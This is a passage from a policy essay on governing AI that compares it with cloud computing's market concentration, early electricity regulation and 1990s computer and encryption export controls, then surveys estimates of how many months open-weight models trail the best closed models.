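The approach fails when the user is the wrongdoer. Guests give a hotel the names it keeps in its database, and the hotel then has a legal duty towards them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model to write malicious code or run a fraud may have no connection with the victims until the attack. No organisation between them holds data it must answer for, and the police have to find the attacker after the harm is done. Criminals can misuse databases too, but a database only stores and sorts what they already have, while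 a capable model can supply skills they lack.

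## Why did cloud computing stay in the hands of a few firms?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet, paying by the hour or the gigabyte much as one pays for electricity. Basic services have become far cheaper since 2006, yet Amazon, Microsoft and Google collect 61% of business spending on cloud infrastructure worldwide, and Amazon and Google keep more than a third of their cloud revenue as operating profit. The cloud is the closest precedent for selling AI by the token. Most AI models also run in these companies' data centres, so oversight could still act through them even if the models became interchangeable.

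### A server for ten cents an hour

The computer scientist John McCarthy suggested in 1961 that computing might one day become a public utility like the telephone system. Customers would use as much as they needed and pay only for that, while somebody else ran the machines. By the early 2000s people called this "utility computing".

Amazon made cloud computing practical in 2006. In March it began renting out storage at 15 cents per gigabyte per month, and in August small servers at 10 cents an hour, with no minimum purchase. A start-up could rent 100 small servers for a day for $240.

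Amazon had experience of running computers on a large scale before it began renting them out. In 2003 two of its engineers, Benjamin Black and Chris Pinkham, wrote a paper about standardising and automating the shop's infrastructure, and they suggested that Amazon could sell the result. In a popular story, Amazon was renting out machines that its shop needed only at Christmas. Werner Vogels, its chief technology officer, has called this a myth, and said that customers would have used up the spare machines within two months. They would also have been unwilling to hand them back every December.

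### Prices fell and margins rose

By April 2014 Amazon's original small server cost 4.4 cents an hour, and by December 2016 storage cost 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month. The economists David Byrne, Carol Corrado and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2018 that, adjusted for quality, Amazon's prices fell about 7% a year for processing and 17% a year for storage between 2009 and 2016. Competition sped up the decline. On 25 March 2014 Google cut its storage price by 68% for most customers. Amazon cut its own by an average of 51% the next day, and Microsoft followed within a week.

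The trend since then is less clear. Amazon's standard storage price was still 2.3 cents in 2025. The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), found that some cloud prices had risen in recent years and others had fallen (*Summary of final decision*, 2025).

Amazon's cloud business had an operating margin of 17% when Amazon first published its results in 2015, a year after a price war that had looked like the start of a commodity trap. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after running costs and the wear of equipment, but before interest and tax. In the third quarter of 2026 the business made $17.8 billion on sales of $46 billion, a margin of about 39%, according to figures in Haranas (2026), *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*. Google's cloud business lost money until 2023, but its margin is now about 36%, up from 24% a year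 earlier, though its figures include office software such as Gmail for companies. Microsoft does not publish the profit of its cloud, Azure.

The CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft had for years earned substantially more than investors would normally require on the money invested. High margins alone wouldn't show this, because cloud companies have to spend enormous sums on data centres first.

The combined cloud market share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google has barely changed since 2023. Synergy Research Group, a firm that estimates cloud spending, put it at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025 (*Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025). In the third quarter of 2026 it was 61% again, with Amazon at 26%, Microsoft at 19% and Google at 16%. The whole market had grown by 55% in a year, to $168 billion a quarter (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). Estimates of the three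 firms' share depend on how the market is defined, and the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* cites 74% for 2023.

AI has brought in some new competitors. Anthropic and SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's xAI in 2026, entered Synergy's top ten for the first time, with market shares of 2% and 3%. Synergy's chief analyst expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit, and some to merge.

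### Why customers stay

A provider must pay for data centres, networks and servers before it has customers, and can recover little of that money if it fails. Larger providers also have lower average costs. This explains why few companies enter the market, but three efficient companies selling the same thing could still undercut each other until little profit was left. That has not happened, largely because customers find it hard to leave. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider in a year.

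Narayanan and Kapur studied six industries that needed heavy investment in infrastructure and found that only cloud computing and chip manufacturing had avoided becoming commodities. They attribute the cloud's success in this to managed services, fees for moving data out, and contracts that commit customers to a set amount of spending.

Managed services are probably the most important reason. Any provider can rent out a plain server, and a program that runs on one will usually run on another. But Amazon also offers DynamoDB, a database it runs for customers. They don't have to install, repair or expand it, so they need fewer staff. But their programs have to use DynamoDB's own commands, and no other cloud sells it, so leaving means rewriting the programs, as it did for Oracle's customers. Each cloud also has its own system for controlling which employees and programs may use what, and a company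 that moves has to rewrite those rules.

The fee for moving data out, known as an egress fee, is easier to measure. At Amazon's long-standing list prices, a customer who stores 100 terabytes pays about $2,250 a month and would pay about $7,800 to send it all elsewhere over the internet. Moving data in is free. Egress fees also discourage customers from using two clouds together, because they pay whenever data passes from one to the other.

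In a committed-spend agreement, a customer promises to spend a minimum amount with one provider over several years in exchange for a percentage discount, as the CMA's *Committed spend agreements working paper* explains. Suppose a company has promised Amazon $10 million a year and uses exactly that much. If it moves $2 million of work to Google, it pays Google and still owes Amazon the $2 million. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, worried in its *Cloud services market study final report* that such discounts encourage customers to keep all or most of their work in one place. The CMA later found that the agreements did not harm competition, because rival providers could match them profitably. This finding weakens this part of Narayanan and Kapur's explanation, although it applies only to the agreements as they stood in 2025.

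Few customers avoid the problem by using several clouds. The CMA's *Appendix I Prevalence of multi cloud* roughly estimates that 6.8% of customers did in 2020 and 7.5% in 2023. Large customers use several clouds more often, but still spend most of their cloud budget with one provider.

Microsoft has a further advantage because it sells software that companies already depend on, such as Windows Server. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged Amazon and Google more for this software than it charged its own cloud customers. Amazon hopes for a similar advantage in AI. Matt Garman, the head of its cloud business, says customers want AI to run close to their data, and Amazon already holds most of it. If he is right, customers could choose freely between models and still buy them all from the same cloud.

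### What regulators did about switching

The CMA's investigation concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40% of the market for basic cloud computing, and Google had 5 to 10%. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that if prices were 5% too high, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year. The investigators recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation that would let it impose binding rules on them.

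The board declined, at least for now, and in March 2026 accepted voluntary promises instead. Amazon and Microsoft would drop egress fees for customers who were leaving, lower them for customers using several clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's (CMA, *Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026). The law firm Macfarlanes objected that no legal framework exists for monitoring or enforcing such promises. It also warned that a later formal investigation, if needed, would cause delay when delay could do the most harm (*CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, 2026).

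By October the companies had kept some of the promises, dropping the fees for leaving and beginning to connect their data centres to their rivals', starting with Google's, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*. The CMA still wanted customers to be able to manage access rights across clouds more easily. On 19 November, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), it asked developers for evidence about this and about Kubernetes, free software that runs programs in much the same way on any cloud.

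The CMA's toughest proposal, set out in its *Proposed decision* (2026), is to give Microsoft strategic market status for its business software. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027. One of the CMA's first questions would be whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot.

The European Union chose binding rules for every provider. Under its Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, customers can leave with no more than two months' notice, and the old provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. Providers may charge customers no more than the cost of the move until 12 January 2027, and may not charge for it after that. Google told the CMA that its 60-day period for moving out free of charge was long enough to meet the Act's timetable, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*.

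The Data Act does least about lock-in to managed services, which is the strongest form. The seller of a plain server has to help a leaving customer get comparable results elsewhere, but the seller of a managed service only has to make its interfaces open and let customers export their data. The customer still has to rewrite the programs that use the service.

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission also named Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds "gatekeepers" under another law, the Digital Markets Act, a status that carries extra legal obligations. They are the first cloud services with this status and have six months to comply, according to KBY Technologies' *EU Digital Markets Act* (2026).

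### A fault in Virginia

Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, Amazon's database service DynamoDB stopped responding in the company's oldest and largest group of data centres, in northern Virginia. Computers find the service by looking up its name in a directory, which Amazon updates with automatic programs. One program ran late and overwrote a new entry with an old one. Another then deleted the old entry as out of date, leaving the directory with no address for the service.

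Amazon's engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the failure had spread by then. The system that starts new servers depended on DynamoDB and had built up a backlog it could not clear. Amazon declared its services back to normal about fourteen and a half hours after the outage began.

Downdetector, which tracks outages, received 17 million problem reports from users in more than 60 countries. The outage disrupted Snapchat, Signal, Roblox, Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority's website. Some customers outside Virginia had trouble because a few of Amazon's worldwide functions, including changes to access rights, relied on the Virginia site.

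Companies that ran their own servers probably had more breakdowns, but not all at the same time. The CMA argues that using more than one cloud would make businesses more resilient, and it would if they kept a working copy of their systems on the second cloud. That is expensive, and it would be hardest for the companies that depend most on managed services.

### Supervising the supplier as well as the bank

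Financial regulators have long held banks responsible for the technology they buy. That works badly when hundreds of banks use the same cloud provider, because no single bank can thoroughly inspect a company like Amazon or change how it works, and each bank's supervisor sees only that bank's contracts.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, deals with both problems. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts. European supervisors collected the registers, worked out which suppliers many firms relied on and could not easily replace, and in November 2025 named 19 of them as critical. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on the list, as are Oracle, IBM and Bloomberg.

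A lead supervisor can now demand documents from these suppliers, inspect their premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection or a request for information can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. A supplier may reject a recommendation and give its reasons, but national authorities can then, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. This threat is weakest for banks that depend heavily on one cloud, where it matters most, because they could not leave quickly without endangering their customers.

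Concentration made this kind of supervision practical. Nineteen suppliers are few enough for a small team to know well, and an improvement at one of them protects every bank that uses it. If the cloud market had been made up of thousands of small sellers, one fault would have done less damage, but supervisors would have had no obvious place to start.

### What a cloud provider can know and stop

Large cloud providers easily pass the first chokepoint test, whether an overseer can compel them, because they have staff and data centres in most countries that might want to regulate them. But the three leading providers are all American, and a 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data the companies hold abroad. Other governments can therefore regulate these companies but do not have final authority over them.

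The second test, what the provider can see, depends on the service. A provider always knows which account is paying, which machines it rents and where, how heavily it uses them, and how much data goes in and out. A customer who keeps thousands of linked AI chips fully busy for two months is probably training a large model. One whose use rises every morning and falls every night is more likely to be answering the public's requests. These patterns don't show whether a model is for designing medicines or writing malicious code. Providers generally promise not to look at what customers do on rented servers, and some chips can now encrypt data even while processing it. But if the customer uses a model that the provider runs, every request passes through the provider's systems, which can scan it for abuse.

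Microsoft ran into this limit in 2025. In August the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft said that it did not look at the customer's content when it investigated. It relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the customer was using in the Netherlands, and these supported parts of the report. In September it cut off some of the unit's services, but it had learned what to look for from journalists.

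The third test is what the provider can stop. A cloud provider can close one customer's account without affecting the others. Amazon did this to Parler, a social network, in January 2021 because Parler had failed to remove violent posts around the time of the attack on the US Capitol. Parler was offline for about five weeks.

Parler came back by finding another host, which is a weakness under the fourth test, what gets past the control. According to the *Guardian*, the Israeli unit also moved its data off Azure within days of the first reports and planned to use Amazon. Ordinary customers can switch to a smaller or foreign provider, or use their own machines. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which few places have, so proposals for identity checks on cloud customers and reports of large training runs focus on customers who train such models. A developer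 that builds its own data centre doesn't need a cloud provider, and neither does someone who runs a small open-weight model on a home computer.

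## How did governments keep control over electricity and lose it over computers and encryption?

American governments have regulated electricity companies for more than a century. They also restricted exports of powerful computers and strong encryption for decades, but they had to raise the limit on computers repeatedly in the 1990s and largely gave up restricting encryption in 2000. These cases bear on AI because a company that sells answers from large data centres is somewhat like an electricity company, while a published model is more like encryption software.

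### Insull's bargain

In the 1890s, several electricity companies often competed in the same American city. Each needed a franchise, the city's permission to run wires along its streets, and cities granted franchises freely. In Chicago, 45 firms had the legal right to sell electricity in 1907.

Samuel Insull, the head of Chicago Edison, thought competition between electric companies was wasteful. Competitors built duplicate power stations and wires, and investors who feared the next competitor demanded high returns. In June 1898 he proposed giving one company the exclusive right to serve each area, in exchange for letting public officials set its prices at "cost, plus a reasonable profit". Bradley (1996), in *The Origins of Political Electricity*, quotes the speech and argues that Insull mainly wanted protection from price wars that were good for customers. McDonald (1958), in *Samuel Insull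 and the Movement for State Utility Regulatory Commissions*, is more admiring and says Insull shocked his contemporaries by insisting that a monopoly needed public control.

Most other electricity executives disliked Insull's plan until they came to fear city ownership more. The number of city-owned systems more than doubled between 1900 and 1910, to 1,534. In 1907 the industry's trade association backed Insull, and New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions power over electricity prices. The economist John Commons, who had worked closely with Insull, drafted Wisconsin's law, which other states copied. Massachusetts had had a commission since 1887, and by 1915 there were 33 state commissions.

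Knowledge Problem's *Is Our 20th-Century Grid Up to the Current Task?* explains cost-of-service regulation, the method the commissions used. A commission reviews the company's costs, decides which of its assets serve the public, and allows a return on the money invested in them. Suppose a utility has power stations and wires worth $100 million, costs $20 million a year to run, and is allowed an 8% return. The commission lets it collect $28 million a year, which is 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour if it sells a billion kilowatt-hours.

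### Why wires gave regulators a lasting hold

Electricity companies couldn't escape their regulators by moving. They needed the public streets for their wires, which made the city the natural authority over them (Lyon and Wilson 2012, *Capture or contract?*). Their wires and power stations were expensive, lasted for decades and were useless anywhere else, so a company that disliked a commission's decision usually had to accept it or sue.

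Commissions required utilities to keep accounts in a standard form, so they could see costs and profits in detail. They knew little about how customers used electricity, but they didn't need to, because their aim was to control prices and service. They could act without cutting off anyone's power, by refusing a price rise or ordering a company to change how it treated its customers. Customers had few ways to avoid the regulated utilities. A factory could run its own generator, and a household could burn gas or kerosene, but neither was an easy substitute once people had electric motors and appliances.

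The weak point was the size of the regulator's territory. Early power stations used direct current, which loses too much voltage to travel far, so each served a small area. Alternating current let one large station supply many towns. By 1917, according to Lyon and Wilson's figures, electricity was cheapest to generate in a plant big enough for a third of an average state's population. A city council could not sensibly supervise a company that large, and some councils had extorted bribes from smaller ones by threatening to let in a competitor. State commissions solved both problems for a while.

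Electricity companies then outgrew state regulation. Investors built layers of holding companies, which exist to own controlling shares in other companies. With just over half the shares at each level, an investor three layers up could control a utility with about an eighth of its share capital. By the late 1920s, 16 holding companies controlled more than three-quarters of American electricity generation.

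A state commission could examine the utility in its own state but had little power over a parent company in another. *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff report from the SEC, the federal stock market regulator, describes how holding companies borrowed too much, told investors too little, and made deals with their own utilities that tended to keep the utilities from lowering prices. For example, a parent could overcharge its utility for engineering or management, and the utility could then report the charge to the commission as a cost. The group Insull built, one of the largest, collapsed in 1932 and cost investors more than $2 billion.

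The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required holding companies that operated across several states to register with the SEC. In general, each could keep only one connected system of utilities and closely related businesses, and it needed approval to issue shares or buy more utilities. The SEC had largely finished reorganising the industry by 1952, and in the early 1980s it told Congress that the law had served its purpose and could be repealed. After another review in 1995, its staff still wanted regulators to be able to inspect the books of every company in a group. Congress repealed the act in 2005 but kept a similar inspection power.

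### Did regulation keep utility profits thin?

In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust litigator, describes how electric motors let factories reorganise their work and become far more productive. Utilities could not take a share of those gains because they sold electricity by the kilowatt-hour at prices that commissions capped, couldn't see which manufacturers were using it best, and did not know how to run factories themselves. He thinks AI suppliers face none of these limits, since nobody caps their prices, they can see what their customers build, and Microsoft and Google already sell competing applications.

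Narayanan and Kapur accept that the history can be read this way, but they expect competition between similar models to reduce profits even without a regulator.

The early history of electricity gives them some support. The economist Gregg Jarrell compared states that created commissions early with those that waited. In 1912, Bradley reports, utilities in the early states had prices 46% lower and gross profits 38% lower than those in the other states. Once the commissions were working, prices in the early states fell more slowly than elsewhere and profits rose. Competition seems to have held down these companies' prices and profits more than regulators did.

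This is usually called regulatory capture, meaning that the companies came to control the commissions. A more innocent explanation is that investors needed higher prices before they would pay for big power stations. Lyon and Wilson tested that explanation with census data from 1902 to 1937. If regulation had reassured investors, utilities should have built more capacity after it began, but they built substantially less, which fits capture better.

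Other economists doubted that commissions had much effect either way. George Stigler and Claire Friedland argued in 1962 that customers and costs responded so strongly to prices that regulators had little left to do, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Stigler taught. Friedland later found that their estimate of the effect on prices was about ten times too small, though even the corrected figure was only marginally significant.

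Jarrell's evidence counts against Kshirsagar's argument only for the period when several companies competed. It can't show what a utility with a local monopoly and no regulatory commission would have charged, which is the situation that worries him. Cloud providers also fit his argument because they have kept wide margins without price caps, although the difficulty of switching providers would also explain those margins. If AI ends up with one or two suppliers, the thin profits of electricity companies are a poor guide to what those suppliers will earn.

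### The computer speed limit

The United States and its allies restricted computer sales to communist countries from the late 1940s, because governments used the machines to design nuclear weapons and break codes. The controls worked well at first. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the US departments of commerce and defence, found few cases during the Cold War of a communist country secretly obtaining and using a powerful Western computer.

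Personal computers made the old approach impossible, because by the mid-1980s manufacturers in many countries were making millions of small machines and selling them through shops. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted export controls on the first of them, including IBM's PC-XT, and concentrated on controlling the fastest computers. Only American and Japanese firms competed seriously in that market, and the two governments had agreed in 1984 to control exports together.

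The rules needed a definition of a supercomputer, and the United States kept changing it. The early limits were in Mflops, or millions of floating-point operations (calculations on numbers such as 3.14) per second. From 1991 they were in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which also counted other kinds of calculation. The two units are roughly equivalent.

| Date | Limit | What it applied to |
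|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 Mflops | New machines, under the informal agreement with Japan |
| December 1988 | 160 Mflops | Proposed definition, equal to the peak speed of the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1976 |
| January 1990 | 100, 150 and 300 Mflops | Proposed levels, depending mainly on the destination |
| June 1991 | 195 Mtops | New agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | Revised agreement; the US had wanted 2,000 |
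| January 1996 | 7,000 Mtops | Civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia; 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 Mtops | The same civilian buyers; 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 Mtops | The same civilian buyers; 12,500 for military buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 Mtops | Both groups |
| January 2001 | 85,000 Mtops | Both groups |
| January 2002 | 190,000 Mtops | Both groups |

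The dates from 1999 are announcement dates, and some limits took effect months later. Between June 1991 and January 2002 the limit rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about every thirteen months.

The export-control limit had to rise because fast computers were no longer rare, custom-built machines. In the 1970s a supercomputer had its own custom processor, and its maker might sell a few dozen. By the 1990s manufacturers were building powerful machines out of many ordinary processors, so each new generation of mass-produced chips made all these machines faster. A customer could buy one with few enough processors to stay under the limit and add more later. People could also link ordinary machines into a cluster, which the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts as a high-performance computer. In 1999 a new Apple desktop computer was fast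 enough to fall under some of the controls, so Apple advertised it surrounded by tanks.

### What made a computer controllable

In working out where to set a limit, Goodman and colleagues reasoned that some computers were impossible to control whatever the law said. A computer was harder to control if it was small, easy to expand, made in large numbers, and sold by many makers through many dealers. Control is also easier when customers depend on the manufacturer. A room-sized machine that needs the maker's engineers to install and repair it is harder to hide, and harder to keep running without the maker's help, than a workstation that arrives in a box. The conditions for exporting a supercomputer to a risky destination could include 24-hour surveillance and checks on its activity records, which no one could have imposed on thousands of workstations.

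In mid-1995, the limit of control was estimated at 4,000 to 5,000 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). One group of American military research and design tasks needed at least about 7,000 Mtops, and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, needed at least about 10,000. A control threshold made sense only if it was above the speeds that could no longer be controlled and below those needed for dangerous uses.

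In 1995 such a gap existed, but it was closing. They expected the uncontrollable level to reach about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997, which was above the level of the first group of tasks, and to pass 16,000 Mtops before 2000, which was above the start of the second group. They suspected that most military uses of fast computers were already possible on machines nobody could control, or soon would be. They recommended reviewing the limit at least once a year.

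In October 1995 President Clinton announced a large increase in the performance threshold for computer export controls, and *Building on the Basics* provided much of the basis for it. Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* that controls were still viable but much weaker. Few uses by then met all three of their conditions: the use was extremely important to national security, a hostile country was likely to pursue it, and the computers it needed could be controlled.

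Government auditors were less sure that control had become impossible. GAO (1998), from Congress's audit office, repeated the 1995 study's warning that a limit below 7,000 Mtops would be expensive and increasingly useless, but objected that the study had not backed up its claim that the machines were uncontrollable. Although officials were fairly confident about which computers they could no longer control, another GAO audit, *Export Controls* (1998), found that the government had not worked out how particular countries might use such computers, or how fast the computers would have to be, except for nuclear weapons.

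Governments could easily take legal action against sellers throughout this period. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and paid an $8.5 million fine, but this did not bring the computers back. Export licensing gives a government one good chance to stop a sale. After that, the government depends on inspections that the buyer's country may refuse.

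### Encryption after publication

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, United States export rules classed strong encryption software as a weapon. From 1992, companies could easily get permission to export some products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number, so a 128-bit key has about 300 million billion billion times as many. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's browser in eight days using about 120 workstations and two larger computers. By early 1997 a student at Berkeley needed three and a half hours to break a similar key.

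The export limits did affect companies. Netscape produced a 128-bit browser for Americans and a 40-bit one for everyone else, and most foreign users accepted the weak version. The limits did much less to stop people determined to get strong encryption. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Others put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Customs officials investigated him for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

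The rules also did not cover printed books. In 1997 PGP's supporters printed the source code of a new version, more than 6,000 pages, and sent it legally to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies were losing sales to these foreign competitors, which the rules did not cover.

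Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he would need a licence as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995. A federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled that source code was speech protected by the US Constitution and that the licence requirement was unlawful censorship. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one. The full appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the case never produced a final ruling from a higher court.

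The new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could export most encryption products with keys of any length after a single government review, except to a few countries under embargo. People could post source code online if they told the government where to find it.

In 1993 the US government tried to keep control over encryption by proposing the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two government agencies kept copies of the keys. Few people wanted a phone whose calls the government could decrypt when they could get other encryption, and the plan failed.

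Encryption passed the first of the four chokepoint tests only for companies, because officials could give orders to Netscape but not to an unknown person copying PGP. They also could not see who had a copy or make a copy stop working. Even the controls that did work left a security weakness behind. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers, and about a third of websites with trusted certificates, into using weak keys of the kind the old export rules had required.

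### What investigators used instead

Investigators turned to the places where messages were still readable. A 1994 law made phone companies build their networks so that police with a court order could listen in, although it did not make them decode calls that customers had encrypted themselves. Investigators also turned to email and storage companies, because most people left their messages and files with a few large firms that could read them and had to comply with warrants.

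Police also targeted the devices. In 1999 FBI agents secretly installed a recorder on the computer of Nicodemo Scarfo, whom they suspected of running an illegal gambling business, and captured the password to his PGP files. In 2020 French police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and used software on the phones to read messages before encryption. The FBI went further and secretly ran its own encrypted phone company, ANOM, whose customers used about 12,000 devices. ANOM helped police in many countries arrest more than 800 people in June 2021.

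These methods catch criminals, but they work only on a suspect, device or company that police have already identified. The export rules were meant to stop people unknown to the police from using encryption, which these methods cannot do. Companies have also started to close some of the gaps by encrypting messages so that even they can't read them.

### Where AI fits

Governments kept control longest where customers needed a constant supply from a company that could not move. Households use electricity all the time, so orders to a utility soon affect what they get. Computer owners need the manufacturer mostly for repairs and upgrades, and workstations required less of both than the supercomputers they replaced. People who have downloaded an encryption program can keep using it without the supplier. Having few suppliers helped the United States and Japan control the fastest computers while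 the two countries made nearly all of them, but it would not have helped with encryption, because one published copy was enough for a program to spread.

The three comparisons are more useful for the separate parts of AI than for AI as a whole. Arguably, the whole fits none of these cases neatly, and the comparisons predict very little about it because they point in different directions.

A large data centre is about as hard to move as a power station and depends on the local electricity grid, but its customers can be almost anywhere. Even if a government regulates every data centre on its territory, people there can still use models that run abroad. Supply from abroad was never much of a problem for electricity commissions.

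AI chips are closer to the computers of the 1990s. Current export controls on them also use performance limits, and some AI laws set thresholds for the computation used in training, so both could go out of date in the same way. But a smuggler who gets a few dozen advanced chips still can't train a frontier model. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at only one to three years, so a developer who wants to keep up has to keep buying new ones. A government that controls the suppliers therefore has more than one chance to block a sale.

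Published model weights cannot be recalled, just as PGP could not be. But PGP ran on home computers, while the largest open-weight models need hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so many people use them through hosting companies that governments can regulate. Smaller models do run at home. It is also unclear whether courts would extend Patel's reasoning to weights, because programmers read and discuss source code but cannot make sense of a model by reading its billions of numbers.

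The question Goodman and colleagues asked about computers in 1995 applies to all of these parts. Do the uses an overseer fears require more than anyone can already buy or download? For computers, the gap between what those uses required and what anyone could buy was about 2,000 Mtops, and Goodman and colleagues expected it to close within about two years. For AI models, the size of the gap depends on how far the best closed models are ahead of the open-weight ones, and for how long.

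## How long does the lead of the best AI models last?

On general tests, an open-weight model usually matches the best closed model's score two to six months after the closed model comes out. The delay is longer for hacking skills and for tests with secret questions, where one estimate is eight to ten months. A model that fits on a home computer takes up to a year to catch up. During that time, an overseer can still control a new capability through the few developers that have it.

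### Counting the days

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, lagged behind closed models. Kimi scored 337 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes for comparing models over time. The first publicly available closed model to score at least that high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

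On 3 December Raschka counted again and got 93 days, because Kimi was still the best open-weight model and Fable 5.1 was 29 days older. The lag grows by a day every day and drops only when somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Suppose that a new open-weight leader appears every 90 days and is 60 days behind when it comes out. The lag then climbs from 60 days to 150 before each release and averages 105, so people can quote very different but accurate figures by choosing different dates.

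The lag on release day measures how long the closed developer was ahead of anything people could download. Customers can use the later figure to see how old the abilities of today's best open-weight model are. Neither predicts how long the newest closed models will stay ahead. By 3 December Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which scored 368, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will reach that score.

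Closed models' scores also rise in jumps, so a small difference in an open-weight model's score can change its measured lag by months. An open-weight model that scores one point above an old closed model, rather than one point below, can look closer to the frontier because its nearest match is now a newer model.

Raschka's other release-day figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, 95 days in 2026.

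### Five ways of measuring

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and averages the lag over a period. It reported an average of three months in October 2025 and, in May 2026, an average of four months since January. That increase is probably too small to count as a trend, because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open-weight models in the May data, scored 152, with a confidence interval from 148 to 159. That range extends from below the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to above that of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6.

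Another analysis from 2026 pooled 17 tests, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. The analysts set score thresholds on each test, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. Across about 110 of these crossings, open-weight models lagged by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones. This method tends to give longer lags than Raschka's because an open-weight model that jumps from 20% to 40% crosses several thresholds at once, and closed models may have passed the lower ones long before.

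The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag in hacking skills separately, because it gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

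Epoch AI repeated the exercise in October with its own index of hacking skills (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, while the leading closed models scored 171. The best closed models had scored about 160 six or seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

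In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) doubted that one set of tests could cover several years, because developers eventually master every test. They divided the history into three eras with different tests and timed how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model to lead each era.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
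|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Analysis of 17 tests, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Analysis of 17 tests, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Coding, research and computer use | 4.8 and 6 months |
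| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs | 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, November 2026 | General index, one model on release day | 64 days |

### Why the answers differ

Some of the difference comes from when the lag was measured. Epoch AI measured GLM-5.3 in mid-October, but the model had been available since 21 August at the latest. On its release day, the same method would have given a lag of about five months or less.

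The choice of tests can make a bigger difference. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's closed model o1-preview 130 days after o1-preview's release in September 2024. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the same period, R1 was still 12 points behind. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

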